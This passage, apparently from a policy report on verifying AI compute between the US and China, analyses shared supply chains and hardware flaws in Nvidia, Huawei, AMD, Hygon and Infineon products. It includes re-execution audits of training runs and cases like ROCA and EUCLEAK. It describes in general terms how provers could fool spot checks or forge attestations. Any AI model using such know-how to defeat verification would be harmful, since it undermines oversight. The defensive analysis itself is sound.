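The 950DT needs real HBM, and accounts of where that memory comes from conflict. Epoch AI's median estimate is that CXMT and a smaller firm, XMC, could supply enough for 240,000 chips in 2026, with smuggled stacks going into another 80,000. Tom's Hardware reports that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume. It puts the yield of CXMT's newest stacks at 20–30%, against about 70% at SK hynix, and found no confirmed production at XMC. CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026), relaying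 Reuters, reports that Chinese chipmakers have been getting HBM from SK hynix, Samsung and Micron on the grey market since the controls tightened. If Tom's Hardware is right about Chinese output, a larger share of 950DTs contain foreign memory than Epoch AI estimates. A buyer could open a chip to see whose memory it contains, but another chip with the same label might contain a different company's.

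Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC also made Huawei's latest Kunpeng processor, and the switches that link accelerators into one machine, for buyers acting on Huawei's behalf. They cite no teardown evidence for this, although such evidence exists for the 910C. If it holds for the 950 systems, SMIC would make the accelerator, while TSMC, which also makes Nvidia's chips, would make the host processor that starts its programs.

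### The 2025 suspension of design software

Three vendors dominate chip design software: the American companies Synopsys and Cadence, and Siemens EDA, the American-based arm of a German group. In late May 2025 the Commerce Department told all three that they needed a licence to sell design software to China. Synopsys halted its sales and services there and withdrew its financial forecast. Chinese customers lost updates and technical support, and would have lost the tools themselves as their time-limited licences ran out. On 2 July the department lifted the requirement as part of a trade truce in which China resumed rare-earth exports, and the vendors restored access.

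The episode lasted about five weeks, too short to stop many chips, but it gave Chinese companies a reason to replace the tools. Chinese firms such as Empyrean have good products for some steps, especially analogue circuit design. They are weaker in the programs that take a large digital chip from description to finished layout on an advanced process. Huawei, which had been cut off from American vendors since 2019, said in 2023 that it and its partners had built tools for 14-nanometre and older processes. The 950's process is two generations more advanced, and Huawei has not disclosed which software it used.

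Dependence on the three vendors endangers China's chip supply. Its effect on verification is more mixed. If Huawei moves to Chinese tools, its chips and Nvidia's will be less likely to share a software error, so the suspension may unintentionally make the two companies' chips somewhat more independent in the long run. But less mature tools probably make more errors of their own.

### How a design tool could put one flaw into two chips

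Suppose two engineers at rival companies independently design different circuits to count an accelerator's operations. Both know that an attacker might disturb the count with a brief jolt to the power supply, so both store it twice and add a check that raises an alarm when the copies disagree.

1. Each engineer describes the circuit in a specialised programming language.
2. A synthesis program translates the description into logic gates, simplifying as it goes. It notices that the two copies always hold the same number, treats the second one as waste, and merges them.
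3. The alarm now compares a number with itself. The program sees that this can never raise an alarm, and deletes the check too.
4. A placement program arranges the gates and the wires between them. Every test that feeds in ordinary numbers still passes, because the circuit counts correctly.
5. Both companies manufacture a counter with no protection against the attack.

No one acted in bad faith, and strictly speaking the program made no error, since removing duplicates is one of its purposes. Engineers know about this problem and mark duplicate circuits that the program must leave alone. A true bug could still remove them without warning, for instance by causing the program to ignore the mark in some rare case.

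A second vendor's tool can catch many of these problems. Designers commonly run an equivalence checker, a program that tries to prove that the gates compute the same function as the original description. If the synthesis program wired a gate wrongly, or a saboteur had rigged it to add a secret trigger, the function would change and an independent checker should detect it. A checker from the same vendor might misinterpret the description's language in the same way as the synthesis program and miss the error.

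But the merged counter would pass any checker of this kind, because the checker compares only answers, and the circuit gives identical answers to every ordinary input with or without the second copy. To find the fault, someone has to look for the duplicate by name in the finished gates or attack a sample chip. The checker also can't catch errors in the engineer's description, faulty data about the foundry's process that both vendors' programs rely on, or changes made after the last check.

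The three vendors also license design blocks. If both rivals use the same block, buying tools from one vendor and a checker from another does not remove that shared dependency.

### Shared faults and cut supplies

Among the remaining shared levels, lithography machines should worry a Verifier least, although they worry Chinese planners most. A lithography machine prints whatever pattern the chipmaker loads into it. To put the same backdoor into a Rubin and an Ascend, a saboteur at ASML would have to make the machines at two foundries recognise two unrelated designs and change the right few transistors in each. Withholding machines is far easier. ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet machines, the most advanced kind, and export controls keep them out of China. Its older NXT:1980 machines can print circuits of the kind in the Ascend, and Patel and colleagues note that the rules allow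 these into China, including certain SMIC facilities.

The Arm instruction set is also a weak connection between Nvidia and Huawei, since each company designed its own cores. Shared design habits may matter more than a shared instruction set. In 2018 researchers showed that a vulnerability called Spectre affected processors from Intel, AMD and Arm designers, because all of them had adopted the practice of guessing which instructions would come next. The vulnerability did not come from a shared supplier, so an audit of suppliers would not have found it.

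| Shared level | Could it put the same fault in both systems? | Could someone cut the supply? |
|---|---|---|
| Arm instruction set | Only through an error in the specification | Yes, for new versions |
| Design software and licensed blocks | Yes | Yes, as in 2025 |
| Lithography machines | Very unlikely | Yes, and controls already limit it |
| Foundry | Yes for the 910C; for the 950, perhaps through host processor and switches | Yes |
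| Memory | Yes, if the same maker supplied the same generation | Yes, and controls already limit it |
| Firmware | No known shared code | No |
| Linux and other open software on the host | Yes, but repairable | Hardly |

Rowhammer is a known weakness of working memory that lets a program flip bits it has no permission to access by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows. How easily this works varies between makers and between generations of memory. An Ascend with smuggled HBM and a Rubin with HBM4 would have memory from the same maker but different generations, so they would be less likely to have an identical fault.

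The open-source software on the host may be the most practical way to attack both systems at once. Huawei's and Nvidia's servers both commonly run versions of Linux, and a flaw there could let an attacker control what a host sends to its accelerators without tampering with the chips. Such a flaw is also the easiest kind to fix, since operators can install a patch within days.

Governments already think about most entries in the right-hand column. The entries in the middle column get less attention, and the two columns do not match. A Verifier who judged risk by suppliers' nationality would worry about ASML and overlook Linux.

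### Re-running work on the other country's chips

Baker and colleagues suggested running the same computation on devices from different suppliers to expose a backdoor. For example, a computation run on Nvidia's chips could be repeated on Huawei's Ascends and the results compared.

1. The Prover records its starting model, data, code and random seeds, saves the model at intervals, and gives the Verifier a cryptographic fingerprint of everything, so that nothing can change afterwards.
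2. The Verifier picks some intervals at random.
3. A trusted cluster loads the saved model from the start of each interval and repeats the work.
4. The Verifier compares the result with the model the Prover saved at the end.

The trusted cluster must also protect the model. An American company will not run its model on Huawei chips connected to the outside world, so Baker and colleagues want small clusters that both sides can physically secure. They list these clusters among the things still to be built, along with tests for code and data that a Prover has designed to fool this kind of partial check.

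The cluster of 10,000 chips from the first section does 7.2 million chip-hours of work in a month, which can be divided into 72,000 intervals of 100 chip-hours. If the Prover has falsified 1% of the intervals, repeating 300 chosen at random would catch at least one falsified interval with a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%. Those checks would take 30,000 chip-hours, about 0.4% of the total. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, does 6.75 times as much arithmetic on paper as an Ascend 950, so about 280 Ascends could do the month's checking within a month. CNews gives a price of over 250,000 yuan ($37,260) for a 950DT, so the cards would cost at least $10 million.

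That is small compared with the cluster under inspection, but the total across a country is large. Checking all of Nvidia's 2026 output at the same rate would take Huawei chips equivalent to about 96,000 H100s, or 11% of everything Huawei will make that year. The share would be higher if, as Epoch AI thinks, Huawei's less mature software gets less out of its chips. Checking Huawei's output with Nvidia chips would use very little of Nvidia's supply.

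The harder problem is that two chips can give different results for the same calculation even when both work as designed. Computers round numbers after each step, so the order of the steps matters. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Going from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Accelerators split huge sums among thousands of arithmetic units, and different designs split them differently. Splitting a job over more chips changes the order again, and a Rubin has twice the memory of a 950DT, so a job that fits on one Rubin would often need two 950DTs.

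The number formats also differ. To save memory, both companies store many numbers in four bits, using only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives, and multiply each small group of numbers by a shared scale. Nvidia's NVFP4 format allows scales such as 1.25, but the open MXFP4 format, which the Ascend 950 supports, allows only powers of two. If the largest number in a group is 7.5, NVFP4 can store it exactly as 6 × 1.25, while MXFP4 has to round it to 6 (6 × 1) or 8 (4 × 2).

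A Verifier can respond in two ways, and the simpler is to accept small differences. In training, these differences grow because each step's result feeds into the next, so the Verifier would have to keep the intervals short and start each one from the Prover's saved model. For text that a model has written, the Verifier could feed the recorded words to the second chip and check that each was a likely choice at that point, because the second chip would soon produce different text if it wrote its own. Any tolerance wide enough for honest rounding also lets a dishonest Prover cheat to some extent, and finding out how much requires measuring the two chips against each other on real work.

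The other way is to force the two chips to agree exactly. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) does this by computing each step at higher precision than the final model needs and then rounding, which hides most differences. When a number is so close to a rounding boundary that two chips might round it differently, the trainer logs which way it rounded and the auditor rounds the same way. This method exactly reproduced the training of an image model and a small language model, GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, across three types of accelerator.

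All three types were Nvidia's, though, and the models were tiny by present standards. Applying the method to a Rubin and an Ascend would require writing every operation so that both chips follow the same order, but Nvidia and Huawei each keep their fastest code private. The method also needs spare precision, and AI accelerators devote most of their hardware to low-precision arithmetic. The Ascend could instead reproduce Nvidia's rounding exactly with integer operations, but this would be many times slower, and 280 cards would no longer be enough.

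There is some evidence that moving between the two platforms is hard even when the results don't have to match digit for digit. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips had delayed the training of the next model from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, and that DeepSeek still served most of its users from Western hardware. DeepSeek had trouble getting good results from the Ascend despite having strong engineers and a strong incentive to succeed.

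If the results differ by more than rounding can explain, the Verifier won't know which chip is wrong, just as with the paired security processors. A third design could break the tie, but the obvious candidates, from AMD and Google, are American, like Nvidia's, and TSMC makes them.

### Distrust on both sides

Governments already suspect each other's accelerators. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a weakened chip designed for the Chinese market. CSIS notes that the summons came a few weeks after the Trump administration reversed its restriction on selling the chip there. The regulator cited claims by American experts that such chips could reveal their location or shut down on command, but did not report finding a backdoor in the H20 itself. Nvidia denied the allegation, and its chief security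 officer, David Reber, argued publicly that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers.

The regulator had some reason to ask, because two months earlier Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to have location verification before they are exported. In the version CSIS describes, companies would have 180 days to add location checks, while the Commerce and Defense Departments studied further measures such as tamper protection and limits on function. The bill also prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process, so it would not mandate the kill switch that Chinese officials may have feared.

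CSIS estimates that a location check would cost under $1 million for new firmware, plus $2.5–12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 servers at known locations. The chip answers a signed question from a nearby server, and its response time limits how far away it can be. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Critics cited in the same analysis say that a smuggler could deceive the system with proxies or artificial delays. Stealing the key that signs the answers would help someone pretend that a chip in Shenzhen is in Singapore, but adding delays would not, because they can only make a chip seem further away.

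The location check and the security features that verification would rely on look much alike to a regulator in Beijing. Both need a key inside the chip, firmware that only Nvidia can sign, and outputs that someone abroad will read. Both governments might agree to such features in a treaty, but Beijing would still rely on an American company to confirm that the firmware does only what the treaty allows. This is a good reason not to rely on the accelerator's own features as the only electronic evidence.

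Trade rules in both countries also make the second chip hard to get. Washington has barred exports of advanced HBM to China since December 2024. It also restricts exports of Nvidia's best accelerators to China, though the Commerce Department said in January 2026 it would review applications to sell the somewhat older H200 case by case. Ámbito's *Con Huawei al frente, los fabricantes chinos de chips aumentaron su precio* reports that Beijing is pushing companies to replace Nvidia's products with Chinese ones.

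In May 2025 the US Commerce Department also warned that anyone, anywhere, who uses Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D without permission risks breaking American export law, because Huawei probably made the chips with American technology. The department didn't have verification in mind, but its guidance, read literally, would require an American inspector to get a licence before using a 910C to check calculations done on Nvidia chips.

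## Hygon's processors and their AMD ancestry

Nvidia and Huawei each design the cores of their own host processors. Hygon, a Chinese company that sells server processors, got its first core from AMD, an American company. Its chips use x86, the same instruction set as Intel's and AMD's. Hygon now describes its processors as its own work. A Verifier who wants one American server and one Chinese server has to know how much of AMD's design remains in Hygon's chips. Neither AMD nor Hygon publishes its circuits, so the best public evidence is the flaws their chips share.

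### The 2016 licence

In 2016 AMD needed money, and China wanted a fast x86 processor that it could call domestic. *China Begins Domestic Production of AMD Server CPUs* (Feldman, 2018) reported that AMD licensed its first Zen core to a group of joint ventures for $293 million plus royalties. The deal required Hygon to sell the chips only inside China. AMD had briefed the US Defense and Commerce Departments beforehand and said that neither objected.

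The work went back and forth between two companies that AMD partly owned. Cutress and Wilson (2020), in *Testing a Chinese x86 CPU*, call them HMC (51% AMD) and Hygon (30% AMD) and describe roughly these steps:

1. AMD licensed the core and a suggested chip layout to HMC.
2. HMC gave Hygon the floorplan, which shows where the parts go on the chip, but not the code from which engineers generate the circuits.
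3. Hygon asked for changes, and AMD's engineers at HMC approved or rejected them.
4. HMC ordered the silicon from GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, and sold it to Hygon.
5. Hygon put the silicon into packages in China and sold the finished processors.

The first Hygon chips, named Dhyana, reached the Chinese market in 2018. They had the same designer and foundry as AMD's server chips of the time, the EPYC 7001 series. Feldman relayed a claim that the two differed only in their identification numbers. Cutress and Wilson found some other differences in two borrowed machines left over from a dissolved American subsidiary. Some instructions ran more slowly than on AMD's chips, and Hygon had replaced the built-in cryptography with Chinese algorithms. AMD would not tell them what else had changed.

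In 2019 the US government put the Chinese parent of the joint ventures on its trade blacklist. AMD could no longer license anything new to it, and placing orders with GlobalFoundries became difficult or impossible. Hygon kept the rights to the first Zen design and continued to develop processors.

Hygon has sold the 64-core C86-4G since 2024. The next generation, the C86-5G, has 128 cores. TechRadar's *Chinese CPU vendor swaps AMD Zen architecture for homegrown one* presents it as a complete break with AMD, but Hygon calls it an "enhanced self-developed microarchitecture" and has published no details of the core. China Daily (2025) also calls Hygon's processors independently developed, in an article about an award to the company. Shilov, in *China's new Hygon CPU spotted with 64 Zen cores*, infers that one C86-4G model contains advanced AMD technology because it fits AMD's SP5 socket. A matching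 socket shows that two chips connect to memory and power in the same way, but it is weak evidence about the cores inside.

### Flaws that Hygon inherited

Linux, the operating system on most servers, has to work around hardware flaws that can't be removed from chips already in use. Its core program, the kernel, contains a table of processors and the flaws that affect each. Part of that table appears below as of September 2025, after Gupta's *x86/vmscape* added a newly found flaw called VMScape. All five flaws could expose data to a program not authorized to read it.

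| Flaw | AMD Zen 1 and 2 | Hygon | AMD Zen 3 and 4 | AMD Zen 5 | Intel Skylake | Intel Sapphire Rapids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retbleed | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Cross-thread return predictions | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Speculative return stack overflow | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| VMScape | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transient scheduler attacks | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |

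Hygon's column is identical to that of AMD's early Zen chips. Intel's Skylake, from 2015, has two of the same four flaws, and Intel's Sapphire Rapids, from 2023, has one. AMD's later cores have only two. In this small sample, the copied core has much more in common with its original than the original has with the same company's later cores.

A "yes" in the table does not always come from a test. According to the Linux kernel's *ChangeLog 6.12.47* (2025), developers added some old Intel chips to the VMScape list without testing them, because they were probably vulnerable. Gupta works for Intel and doesn't mention testing a Hygon machine. If he marked Hygon because its core descends from AMD's, the mark isn't independent evidence of that descent.

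The return stack overflow flaw, also known as Inception, is better evidence because Hygon itself reported it, and a company has little reason to invent a flaw in its own product. AMD's version became public in August 2023. In late September, a Hygon engineer sent a one-line patch that added the company's chips to the list of affected processors, explaining that the flaw "exists on Hygon processors too" (Wen, 2023, *x86/srso*).

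The most telling case is a malfunction that AMD's and Hygon's chips share. AMD's defect number 1235 can make a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running on a server, hang. Secualive's *CVE-2026-64172* reproduces a note from Linux developers who extended AMD's workaround to Hygon, because Hygon's chips derive from first-generation Zen silicon and have the same defect. Editors of old manuscripts use similar reasoning when they treat a shared odd mistake as stronger evidence than shared correct wording that one copy was made from the other or both from a common source.

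Hygon's processors also seem to lack the flaws of AMD's later cores. Linux lists the transient scheduler attacks only for Zen 3 and Zen 4, and AMD's *CPU OP Cache Corruption* lists another flaw only for Zen 2. This is consistent with a licence that covered only the first Zen design. It is weak evidence against the suspicion that Hygon has been getting newer cores from AMD, because AMD's notices cover AMD's own products, and a blank in the Linux table may mean that nobody has checked Hygon's processors.

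Hygon's fixes also came later than AMD's. Phoronix's *Linux Now Mitigating Hygon CPUs For Inception/SRSO Vulnerability* described the 2023 delay as surprising, because people had assumed from the start that Hygon's chips were vulnerable, and the patch only had to direct them to code AMD had already written. During those weeks, anyone who read AMD's announcement had a good idea of where to attack a Hygon server, while its owner had no standard protection. If one bloc relied on AMD's chips and the other on Hygon's, every disclosure about AMD's early Zen chips would leave the Hygon bloc exposed for longer.

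### The microcode flaw of 2025

In February 2025 AMD and Google disclosed CVE-2024-56161, a flaw in how AMD's processors check updates to their microcode. Microcode is the set of instructions inside a processor that controls how it carries out more complicated commands. The processors are supposed to accept only updates that AMD has signed, but the flaw let someone who already had administrator access to a machine install microcode that AMD had not written.

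Google's researchers had reported the problem on 25 September 2024, and AMD had a fix by mid-December (Harper, 2025, *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability*). The faulty check is in code that AMD builds into the chip at manufacture, so AMD's remedy was a microcode update that blocks malicious updates. AMD rated the flaw high severity because it could undo the protection of virtual machines whose owners do not trust the server's operator. In verification, a chip's attestations would face the same danger, because a Prover always has administrator control of its own machines.

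The affected chips included the EPYC 7001, the model most closely related to Hygon's first processors. This suggested that Hygon's chips might be vulnerable too, but reports soon appeared that they were safe. Ground News' *Hygon's chips 'safe' from AMD security flaw amid China's tech self-reliance push* summarises a South China Morning Post article that attributes the finding to analysts, whom the summary does not name. Architects' Tech Alliance's *How HaiGuang's Self‑Developed Security Tech Neutralizes CVE‑2024‑56161 in AMD‑Like CPUs* says the chips are safe because Hygon redesigned the way its processors verify firmware and gave them its own keys.

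The explanation is plausible. Hygon had to replace AMD's cryptography for the Chinese market anyway, and a Chinese company selling to its own government would not want AMD to hold the keys for updates. A redesigned check would remove the flaw, though new keys alone might only make the flaw harder to exploit.

But the article cites no test. It reads like advertising, and its claim that Hygon received the full source code conflicts with Cutress and Wilson's account, in which Hygon saw floorplans. It even mentions a bug that weakens its case. Some earlier Hygon chips could crash after about 1,044 days of continuous running, and AMD has documented a failure after the same period in its own Zen 2 server chips. Either Hygon licensed a design that already had the defect, or the article confused the two companies' products.

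Even AMD's early assurances about this flaw were unreliable. Its first list of affected processors stopped at Zen 4, and it added Zen 5 two months later, in April. Google's team established the problem by experimenting on AMD's chips, and a similar experiment on a Hygon server would show whether Hygon's processors share it. Until someone publishes one, Hygon's immunity is a reasonable guess.

### Encrypted virtual machines

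Hygon claims to have redesigned the part of the processor that verification would use most. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) encrypts each virtual machine's memory, so that the company running the server can't read its customers' data. *Lessons Learned from Blockchain Applications of Trusted Execution Environments* (2022) explains that a separate small processor inside the AMD chip, an Arm Cortex-A5, manages the keys and signs the attestations. Hygon's equivalent is called China Secure Virtualization (CSV).

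| What the technology adds | AMD | Hygon |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypts the virtual machine's memory | SEV | CSV1 |
| Also encrypts the processor's registers when the virtual machine pauses | SEV-ES | CSV2 |
| Also protects memory from changes by the server's operator | SEV-SNP | CSV3 |

Hygon's first two generations follow AMD's closely. AMD introduced its second generation to protect the registers, where a processor holds the numbers it is working on, because the first left them exposed whenever control passed to the server's own software (*Ditto*, 2024). Hygon added the same protection. In Linux, Hygon's code is part of the module for AMD's virtualisation (bug report by wojiaohanliyang, in *Hygon*, 2025).

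The two companies' designs diverge at the third step. With AMD's SEV-SNP, the operator's software still assigns memory to each virtual machine, and the chip checks the assignments against a table. Hygon's CSV3 isolates the data inside the processor and bars the server's operating system from reading or writing the virtual machine's memory at all, according to a Hygon developer, yangge (2022), in *支持Hygon CSV 3 feature*.

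Researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, later found a flaw, which they named StackWarp, that lets an operator corrupt virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP. It affects three recent generations of AMD server chips, Milan, Genoa and Turin. *海光处理器免疫 StackWarp 漏洞的说明*, an unsigned notice on the website of the Chinese server maker H3C, declares Hygon immune because, it says, Hygon's chips do not contain SEV-SNP and CSV3 denies the operator a kind of control over the virtual machine that the attack requires.

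Both reasons concern the protection around the core. The notice does not claim that the core behaves differently from AMD's, and its wording leaves open the possibility that the underlying fault is present but cannot be exploited. That would still benefit Hygon's customers, but the chips would be independent of AMD's only as long as the newer layer of protection holds.

Independent research could show how well CSV3 holds up, but most published work is on AMD. In 2021, for example, a team led by Yinqian Zhang at the Southern University of Science and Technology in China reported that SEV-ES and SEV-SNP could leak information, and AMD confirmed it. Researchers have published far less on CSV, so the flaws that they and kernel developers have confirmed in both AMD's and Hygon's processors are in the cores. If CSV3 has fewer known flaws, that may be because few people outside Hygon have attacked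 it.

Hygon and AMD servers can also share flaws through software that has nothing to do with AMD's core. Insyde, a Taiwanese company, sells the firmware that starts up many makers' computers. In 2022 a single flaw in its code needed separate fixes for Intel, AMD and Hygon machines, according to GCVE's *Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) Hygon 3*. This vulnerability catalogue lists Hygon's platform under AMD's name.

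### The flaws of 2018, which needed no common ancestor

Two chips can have the same flaw even if neither core was copied from the other. Spectre, made public in January 2018, affected Intel, AMD and Arm designs. Meltdown, a second group of flaws made public at the same time, affected most Intel processors of the previous two decades and a few Arm designs, but not AMD's.

Huawei also had to respond, and published its *Security Advisory* (2018) within days of the disclosure. The advisory covered both groups, and Huawei last revised it in December 2021, almost four years later.

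Memory is slow, and a processor that waits for each reply from it wastes most of its time. Many processors therefore use speculative execution, which means they guess the next instructions, start running them, and discard the work if the guess was wrong. For about twenty years, almost nobody realised that the discarded work could leak secrets. Small processors that do not speculate in this way, such as the Arm Cortex-A5 in AMD's security processor, were not affected.

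Some processors that use speculation are not vulnerable to Meltdown. AMD's chips speculate, but they check permissions in a way that avoids the problem. Hygon inherited this advantage along with AMD's flaws, and the Linux kernel exempts both companies' chips from its Meltdown defences. So for flaws that affect only some speculative processors, ancestry was again a better guide to vulnerability than the use of speculation.

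### One maker's flaw in RISC-V, and the other Chinese processors

In August 2024 researchers at CISPA disclosed GhostWrite, a flaw in processors from T-Head, the chip design arm of the Chinese company Alibaba. The processors use RISC-V, an open instruction set that anyone may implement without paying for a licence. GhostWrite let ordinary programs access memory that should have been off limits to them. The mistake was in T-Head's C910 and C920 cores, and RISC-V chips with other companies' cores did not have it. Owners could protect themselves only by switching off the chip's instructions for processing many numbers at once, which slows programs that depend on them.

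The flaw was specific to one designer's cores, but more than one company sold chips that used them. Sophgo, which the United States blacklisted over the die in Huawei's accelerator, had put 64 C920 cores in a server processor, so that processor had the flaw too. T-Head has also published the C910's design for anyone to use. A buyer who picked two RISC-V chips from different brands could therefore have got the same flaw in both.

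The researchers found GhostWrite by running the same instructions on RISC-V processors from different makers and looking for differences in the results. This is a small practical example of what Baker and colleagues propose for verification, and it worked because the cores had separate designers. The same comparison between an AMD chip and an early Hygon chip would have missed every defect that Hygon inherited from AMD.

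China has several other lines of processor, and most are further from the American designs than Hygon's.

| Line | Instruction set | Origin of the core |
|---|---|---|
| Hygon | x86 | AMD's first Zen core, with Hygon's changes |
| Zhaoxin | x86 | Centaur, the American design team of Taiwan's VIA |
| Kunpeng | Arm | Huawei |
| Phytium | Arm | Phytium |
| Loongson | LoongArch, its own | Loongson |
| T-Head | RISC-V | T-Head |

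Loongson's chips used the American MIPS64 instruction set when bit-tech (2018) described them as underwhelming. The company has since replaced it with its own, so its line has the fewest formal ties to Western processors of any in the table. Its fast cores still execute instructions speculatively, so flaws like Spectre remain possible.

### How well each link predicts a shared flaw

A common core lineage is by far the best predictor of shared flaws. All four flaws that the Linux table lists for AMD's early Zen chips also apply to Hygon's, as does an obscure defect that a second team would be unlikely to reproduce by accident. For flaws in the core itself, it is prudent to treat the shared fraction β between a first-generation Hygon chip and an EPYC 7001 as close to one. The link weakens as designers change the core, which is why AMD's Zen 5 has only two of the four flaws. Hygon's C86-5G may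 have changed as much, but the only evidence is Hygon's own claim.

Shared design ideas affect more processors than shared ancestry does, but they make a flaw in one processor a less precise guide to flaws in another. Speculative execution made it likely that any two fast processors would have some flaw of the same type, whoever designed them, but the details and fixes differed from chip to chip. An attacker with a working method for one would usually have to adapt it for the other, whereas a method can work unchanged on processors with a common ancestor.

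A shared instruction set is weak evidence by itself that two chips share flaws. Intel's Sapphire Rapids and Hygon's chips both use x86 but share only one of the four flaws, and that one also applies to every other column in the table. GhostWrite affected only T-Head's cores, although many companies build RISC-V chips.

Hygon's processors and AMD's EPYC share the x86 instruction set, so they can run the same programs unaltered. This would save a Verifier from preparing and checking two versions, but it would also let an attacker's program run on both. A Kunpeng or Loongson server needs its own version of each program, and malicious code written for x86 won't run on it, though a flaw in the source code would usually appear in both versions.

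If Hygon signs with its own keys, someone who steals AMD's keys cannot forge Hygon's attestations, however similar the cores are. An AMD server and a Hygon server would therefore make a useful pair for a Verifier who fears stolen keys or pressure on one manufacturer. A Verifier more worried about an undiscovered error in the processor's core would do better to pair the AMD server with a Kunpeng or Loongson machine, even though far fewer outsiders have searched those processors for flaws.

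## Secure elements: one supplier's flaws and the shared open design

A secure element is a small, separate chip that protects signing keys, whereas AMD and Hygon protect theirs inside large processors. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) lists bank cards, passports and phones among the products that contain one. Most computers have a version called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which records the software the machine started with.

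If a Verifier buys two devices of this kind from different brands so that they will be independent, both may still contain chips from the same supplier. Infineon, a German chipmaker, has supplied many brands, and researchers have twice found a serious flaw in the software it ships with its chips.

### Infineon's flaws of 2017 and 2024

Infineon offers a cryptographic software library with the chip. A company that builds a card or login token on the chip can use the library or write its own code.

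In October 2017 a mostly Czech team published a flaw, now known as ROCA, in how the library made RSA keys. RSA is a common method of signing and encrypting, in which the public key is the product of two secret prime numbers. The library picked its primes from too small a set, most likely to save time, so an attacker could work out the private key from the public one without touching the device. Nemec, Sys and colleagues trace the faulty code to 2012 or earlier in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, and estimate that it was in at least tens of millions of devices. Ars Technica reported in *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017) that the number of vulnerable keys might reach the hundreds of millions.

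The team could recognise a weak key almost instantly, so it searched wherever it could get hold of public keys.

| Where the team looked | Sample | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Estonian citizens' identity cards | 130,152 people | 71,417 keys (55%) |
| Estonian e-residents' cards | 4,414 people | 4,414 keys (100%) |
| Estonian mobile-phone identities | 30,471 people | 0 |
| Laptops with a TPM | 41 | 10 |
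| Programmable smartcards | 25 | 2 |
| Payment cards | 13 | 0 |
| GitHub developers' login keys | 4.7 million | 447 |
| Website certificates | Over 100 million | 15 keys |

E-residents are foreigners to whom Estonia gives a digital identity. Slovakia's identity cards also had weak keys, though researchers had only a few Slovak documents to test. Estonia stands out partly because, unlike most countries, it ran a public directory of its citizens' keys.

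Six of the 13 payment cards had Infineon chips, but none had a weak key, because their makers hadn't used the library to generate RSA keys. The vulnerable devices all used the faulty code, and two products could contain the same chip without sharing the flaw.

For a buyer, though, the code was harder to identify than the chip. CRoCS's *ROCA*, the research group's own page on the flaw, lists Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu among the companies that had issued updates or advice. A Verifier who bought one computer each from HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu could have received the same weak key generator three times. This matters for verification because a TPM signs reports on what software a machine is running, and Nemec and colleagues point out that an attacker who recovers the signing key can forge those reports. They estimate that recovering a key would have cost at most about $40,000 at the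 cloud prices of the time, which is little to a government.

Estonia could update its cards remotely, and it moved them from RSA to elliptic-curve keys, which depend on different mathematics. Most owners of affected devices had fewer options, because the code was in read-only memory. The Estonian company Cybernetica, in *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, concluded that the country should depend less on one identity platform and encourage several alternatives. Estonia already had one alternative, its mobile identities, and none of those in the sample had a weak key.

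Seven years later Roche, of the French security company NinjaLab, disclosed a second flaw, in the library's code for elliptic-curve signatures. A skilled attacker with expensive equipment and a few minutes' access to the device can extract the private key and copy the device. Roche demonstrated the flaw on a YubiKey 5, a popular login token, and on a smartcard from Feitian. He also found strong signs of it in Infineon's TPMs.

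| | Key-generation flaw (ROCA) | Signature flaw (EUCLEAK) |
|---|---|---|
| In the library since | 2012 at the latest | About 2010 |
| Infineon informed | February 2017 | April 2024 |
| Made public | October 2017 | September 2024 |
| Years unnoticed | At least 5 | About 14 |
| Certification | Devices certified under FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria | About 80 Common Criteria evaluations |
| An attacker needs | The public key | A few minutes with the device |
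| Confirmed in | Estonian and Slovak identity cards, TPMs, YubiKey 4 | YubiKey 5 with firmware below 5.7, an older Feitian card |

The two flaws overlapped for at least five years, so some chips probably had both. Passports and identity cards may have the signature flaw too, but Roche did not test any. He names four developers of passport software that use Infineon's library directly. Larger card makers such as Thales and IDEMIA usually write their own, so it is unclear how many countries are affected.

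The Feitian card shows that a Chinese brand may not be independent of a Western one. Feitian is a Chinese company, but this card had an Infineon chip running Infineon's library. After two years of work on the Feitian brand, Roche confirmed his attack on the card on 21 March 2024. He confirmed it on the YubiKey, a Swedish company's product, on 5 April. Feitian told him that it had long since replaced that card model and now writes its own library. His measurements of one newer Feitian token support this.

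Yubico moved to its own library in May 2024, but owners of older YubiKeys cannot upgrade them. Infineon had a working fix by July. In most cases it cannot be installed on chips already in use, so those devices will have the flaw for as long as they are used.

### What eighty evaluations had in common

Common Criteria is the international scheme under which governments certify security products. An accredited laboratory examines the product, and a national public body issues the certificate. Secure elements go through the scheme's most demanding level of attack testing. Infineon's chip families received 77 certificates and 27 smaller renewals, according to totals from Roche's chart, and nobody noticed the vulnerability in their code during that process.

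Suppose each of the 77 evaluations had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw. The probability that all of them would miss it is then

0.95^77 ≈ 2%

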